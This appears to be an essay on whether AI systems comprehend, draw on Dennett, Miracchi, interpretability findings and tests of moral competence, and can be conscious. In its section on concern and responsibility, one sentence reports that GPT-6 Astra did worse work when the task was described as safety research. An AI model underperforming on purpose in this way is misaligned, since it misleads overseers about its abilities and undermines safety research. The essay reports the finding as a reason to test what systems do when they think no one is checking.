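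In Alan Turing's day, a "computer" was a person who did calculations and had to understand arithmetic. Turing realised that a set of switches could do the same work without understanding anything. Dennett concludes that comprehension is built from competences. Parts that understand nothing can make up a person who understands, just as colourless atoms can make up a red object. The parts only need to form a "cascade of uncomprehending competences" with the right organisation. Dennett's committee, whose members are each less clever than the whole, illustrates the same idea.

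Comprehension built in this way comes in degrees. A rat that falls ill after a meal can learn from that one meal to avoid the food's smell. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett treats this as a crude substitute for a model with more comprehension, because anyone who controls the smell can easily trick the rat. He also argues that people learn to use words before they understand what words are, and that even adults adjust what they mean by words to match other people, mostly without noticing.

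This is different from saying that machines merely imitate. Someone who says that the invented interpreter only imitates an interpreter may mean that it will fail when the conversation becomes unfamiliar, which would be a lack of competence. But Dennett's uncomprehending creatures have real competence. The cuckoo does get rid of the eggs, and a program that reliably tells an English-speaking patient what a French surgeon said is interpreting, whatever else it may lack. And if a machine can only imitate, making it more competent only improves the imitation, whereas Dennett thinks that enough competences, suitably organised, amount to comprehension.

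Dennett doesn't specify which organisation is the right one. For animals, he recommends assuming that they lack human-level comprehension until the evidence shows otherwise. This is a sensible starting point for machines too, but it leaves open what evidence would be enough.

### Words without the world

The best-known argument that competent systems merely imitate understanding is a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026). A very intelligent octopus observes the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and then impersonates one of them. It can keep up a friendly chat, but it fails when a good reply depends on connecting words to things it has never observed. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from the form of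 language alone.

The prediction that the octopus will fail is about competence, so researchers can test the same prediction on real systems. The conclusion about meaning depends on a theory of what meaning is. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate. Freire and colleagues point out that on another theory, distributional semantics, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which the octopus could learn from the messages.

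In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) thinks that competent use is what counts. Some linguists had objected that models can't draw the tree diagrams linguists use to analyse sentences. Lupyan answers that a five-year-old can't either, yet uses language very well. This is a good reply to anyone who demands explicit theory from a machine but not from a child. Lupyan also argues that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would notice if it were only parroting. That is less convincing, because people attributed understanding even to ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot.

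### Miracchi's three models

If comprehension is built from simpler competences, an explanation should show how. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi proposed a method for this in 2019 in *A Competence Framework for Artificial Intelligence Research*. It divides the work into three models:

| Model | What it describes | For the invented interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent model | The intelligent behaviour that needs explaining, in mental terms if those fit best | It grasps what a surgeon means and conveys it to the patient |
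| Basis model | The machine's workings, body and surroundings | Attention heads, stored word meanings, the microphone and the room |
| Generative model | How changes in the basis make a difference to the agent | What happens to the conveyed meaning if engineers disable a head or move the microphone |

Miracchi uses the agent model, which describes an agent by its competences, to clarify what makes a system robust, flexible or autonomous. Sosa's account of success that manifests competence describes agents in a similar way.

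The method is not reductive, because it doesn't define the agent's competences as computations. In *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, Miracchi (2020) compares competences to an animal's ability to keep its temperature steady. Several mechanisms contribute to this ability and compensate for one another. Suppose that on a cold night shivering supplies 60 watts of heat and narrower blood vessels save 40. If the vessels stop narrowing, the animal may shiver harder and supply all 100. Its temperature stays the same although the mechanisms have changed, so keeping warm can't be identical to any one of them. The ability still exists entirely in virtue of the mechanisms, the body and the surroundings.

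Miracchi's example of a mental competence is following the rule that you bring a gift when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The same words may not be an invitation if the colleague only wants advice on how to invite somebody else, and a bottle of wine isn't a gift if the guest means to keep it. Miracchi argues that no list of physical inputs and outputs captures the rule, so an explanation of the competence has to mention invitations and gifts.

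This sets a demanding standard for a decomposition. A list of the attention heads that matter for translation belongs to the basis model. The experiments that steered the output language supply a small piece of a generative model, but they explain something fairly simple, which is whether the system writes in French or Spanish. To explain how the invented interpreter grasps what a surgeon means, researchers would first need to measure that grasp, for example by testing whether patients can correctly say what the surgeon wants them to do, across many phrasings and situations. They would then need to find which changes to the program or the room alter the result.

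Miracchi also makes the stronger claim that computation responds only to the form of symbols and so can mimic sensitivity to meaning only in tightly controlled conditions. In 2020 the brittleness of AI systems seemed to support this, but the evidence has since changed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with systematic generalisation and multistep reasoning within bounded domains, and METR's tests include software tasks that take people more than a working day. Brittleness is therefore no longer good evidence that computation can't produce sensitivity to meaning, though these successes don't prove that current models have it.

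The three-model method doesn't depend on that claim. Miracchi and colleagues have applied it to legged robots, which can use opportunities for action in their surroundings without explicitly representing them. But the method starts from a description of an agent in mental terms and is used to explain what makes that description true, so it can't help answer a sceptic who denies that such terms apply to machines.

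### Two arguments against machine minds

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two sceptical arguments that language models have no minds. One is that the models' success isn't robust. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model fails some tasks that a mental capacity would enable it to do, that capacity becomes a worse explanation of its successes.

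How much worse depends on what else could explain the failure. Suppose a tester gives the invented interpreter an even chance of being able to work out what speakers mean. If a program with this ability would fail on a certain excerpt 10% of the time and one without it 60% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

If the recording is so noisy that the failure rates are 50% and 80%, the same failure lowers it only to about 38%. The unfair tests that Firestone, Millière and Rathkopf describe are like the noisy recording.

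People have predictable lapses too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the man in the story was Noah. We don't conclude from this that they can't reason. A similar lapse in a machine might come from answering too quickly by association, and wouldn't show that the machine can't reason in other cases.

It is also unclear how closely a machine has to match human performance. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If having a belief requires this discomfort, a machine without it has no beliefs, but on a looser account even a chess computer has some. Van Duijn and colleagues mention that the primatologist Frans de Waal calls erring on the strict side "anthropodenial", which means dismissing a capacity because a creature doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way.

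The argument from robustness gets weaker as systems fail less often. But robust success wouldn't prove that a system has a mind, since Block's conversing machine would respond sensibly for an hour.

The second argument is that we can explain a model's behaviour by its training or workings, without mentioning a mind, as when people say it is "just predicting the next token" or "just multiplying matrices". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such an explanation makes a mental one unnecessary only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the non-mental one is better.

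Two explanations of the same behavior often don't compete. Nerve cells explain why a person reaches for a glass, but most people think the person's thirst explains it as well. Similarly, predicting text doesn't exclude reasoning. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to complete a logical argument. It might do so from memory or by reasoning, and both are compatible with its having been trained to predict text.

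Where the explanations do compete, the sceptic's has the advantage of assuming less. But "it multiplies matrices" is equally true of a model that translates well and one that produces nonsense, so it can't predict which tasks a model will manage. A mental description can be used to make such predictions. For example, if a model can keep track of what people believe, it should do well on new stories about mistaken beliefs.

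Some sceptics argue instead that the way a model was trained rules out explaining its behaviour in mental terms. Bender and colleagues hold that text from a language model can't reflect any model of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a system might learn to represent what people think while learning to predict what they write or to produce answers they prefer. Whether it does depends on its internal workings, and the training method alone doesn't settle the question.

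### When a mechanism debunks a description

A decomposition is more informative than saying that a model multiplies matrices, because it can show which of several possible methods the system uses. It debunks a mental description if that method would give different results from the ones the description implies. For example, BERT might have worked out who did what to whom, or it might have relied on word overlap, and only the word-overlap explanation predicted its failures.

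If a decomposition finds parts that play the roles a description implies, it explains how that description is true. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss an internal feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that seems to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses come only when the text or picture is about the bridge. The feature also affects what the model does. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

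Beckmann and Queloz count such a feature as evidence of conceptual understanding, the most basic of three kinds. The second kind connects concepts into facts and keeps track of how the world changes. Freire and colleagues mention a possible example, a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered it, the model's moves changed. The third kind is a grasp of principles that unify many facts. The networks that moved from memorised sums to a general method for modular addition fit this description.

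A single decomposition can debunk one description of a system and support another. The study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that the model's own account of its method was wrong, and explained how the model actually adds.

Beckmann and Queloz also argue that a single model can use sophisticated mechanisms for some tasks and shallow shortcuts for others. So it is better to ask whether the invented interpreter understands numbers, or jokes, than whether it understands in general.

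Freire and colleagues are more cautious. Being able to read information from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, and they doubt that even a useful internal representation amounts to human understanding, which develops through physical action and social life. Interventions like the ones on the bridge and the Othello board answer the first worry for those features. They can't answer the second, which is about what we should require before we call something understanding. A sceptic who requires a body can accept every detail of the decomposition and still deny that the system understands, but that denial would give a hospital no new information about which sentences the program will get wrong.

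### Moral competence

The same problem arises when people ask whether AI systems can make moral judgements. According to UAB Reporter (2026), studies have found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. In *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

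Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing for competence. The first, the "facsimile problem", is that a model may reproduce moral arguments from its training data. They propose tests with unfamiliar cases that invite the wrong answer. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one in which a man donates sperm to help his son have a child. The case resembles incest but has different ethical implications. A model that objected to it as incest would probably be responding to the resemblance.

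The second difficulty is that morality depends on many considerations, whose importance varies with the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose that testers vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that the model's verdict changes only with the relevant ones. This resembles Harding and Sharadin's test of whether a model is trying to do a task.

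A story with ten details that can each take two values has 2^10 = 1,024 versions. Changing one detail at a time takes only ten changes, but it can miss details that matter only in combination. For example, whether the spouse hates surprises matters if the lie is about a party, but perhaps not otherwise. The wording and format of the questions should vary too, because researchers have found that models could give opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

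The third difficulty is that moral norms differ between cultures, so testers may not agree on the right answer. Freire and colleagues consider this the most serious problem, because a language model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of its own. But being able to explain several perspectives is useful in an adviser. Switching between them for no relevant reason is a fault, which testers could detect by rewording their questions.

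Good verdicts are only part of moral competence. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise tests that use ready-made stories in which the morally important features stand out. They assess whether a model can identify those features, weigh them, say why they matter, reach a coherent judgement, and recognise when it needs more information. Suppose a patient's daughter asks the invented interpreter, in French, not to translate the word "cancer". A test question about whether interpreters may withhold a diagnosis already points out the moral problem, but in a live conversation the program would have to notice the problem itself and realise that it doesn't know whether the patient has asked not to be told.

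Kilov and colleagues judge models against an ethicist's answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes checking structural conditions instead, before anyone decides which values a model should have. This avoids having to agree on the right answers, but a system with coherent but terrible values could presumably meet those conditions.

May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. He mainly objects that people speak of the models' "moral expertise" when nobody has tests that could establish it. The lack of tests is a reason to suspend judgement, and showing that the competence is missing would also require results from such tests.

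### Concern and responsibility

Some people think that no test of judgement could establish moral competence, because a morally competent agent has to care about others and answer for its actions. Freire and colleagues write that current language models don't have moral competence if the term requires motivation, concern and responsibility. They add that a person, unlike a model, lives with the consequences of a moral decision.

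The objection is right that judging well is different from acting well. A person may know exactly what kindness requires and not care. They could still give good advice, but we wouldn't want them to look after a vulnerable relative unsupervised. Tests of judgement are the relevant ones for a system that only gives advice, but if a system acts by itself, say by allocating organs for transplant, we also need to know what it is inclined to do, especially when it has no reason to think anybody is checking. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work when the task was described as safety research, which shows why ability isn't enough.

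People act on their moral judgements largely because concern makes them want to do what they judge to be right. A machine might have an equally stable inclination to act on its moral judgements without feeling anything. But without feelings, it might fail to notice some of what matters, such as humiliation in a patient's voice. Tests like those of Kilov and colleagues should reveal any such failure.

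Responsibility is harder to test for, because it depends partly on other people. Someone who is responsible for a mistake can be asked to justify it, make amends or accept a penalty. If the invented interpreter withholds a diagnosis, the patient needs someone who can do these things. A high score on a moral test wouldn't make the program able to fill that role, and the hospital and the makers would still have to answer for the decision.

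### Consciousness and moral status

Freire and colleagues distinguish moral competence from moral agency and moral status. Moral agency involves acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility. A being has moral status if it can be harmed or otherwise deserves consideration for its own sake. A newborn baby has moral status but can't make moral judgements, while a system might judge well and have no experiences that could go badly for it.

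Whether a competent machine could be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. Functionalists think that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Biological naturalists, such as the philosopher John Searle, think that consciousness depends on the causal powers of particular physical mechanisms, such as those in living brains. A machine's ability to translate French well doesn't favour either theory. Even for a functionalist, a good test score is weak evidence of consciousness, because systems with very different organisation can get the same score. Some researchers therefore look inside AI systems for features that are important in theories of consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available to many parts of the system.

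A model's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence that it has them. People often describe their experiences in writing, so a model trained to predict human text would produce similar descriptions whether or not it had any experiences. Grzankowski and colleagues find this explanation plausible, although they reject most attempts to explain away apparent signs of a mind in AI models. The explanation removes the statements' value as evidence, but it doesn't show that the model has no experiences.

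Dennett and Miracchi both see a closer connection between competence and consciousness. Dennett thinks that consciousness comes with comprehension, as the brain's simplified picture of its own activities. Miracchi suggests that some tasks may essentially involve consciousness, such as holding a difficult yoga pose, in which people are keenly aware of where their weight is. Consciousness may be essential to how people hold the pose, but a robot might hold it using pressure sensors and motors that work quite differently, so its success wouldn't show that it felt anything.

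Grzankowski and colleagues suggest using different standards for attributing different mental states. On one undemanding account, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and has the usual effects of a belief. In this sense, the invented interpreter might believe that the speaker said "poisson" and not "poison". Consciousness plausibly requires much more, so they recommend greater caution about attributing it.

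Experts have mostly doubted that existing AI systems are conscious, but they are much less certain about future ones. In a 2020 survey that Freire and colleagues cite, about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher estimated a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. These surveys record opinions, and the systems available in 2020 and 2024 were much less capable than today's.

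To find out whether deleting the invented interpreter could harm it, its makers would need a well-supported theory of what makes a system conscious, and enough knowledge of how the program works to tell whether it meets the theory's conditions. Testing it on more French would hardly help them answer this question.
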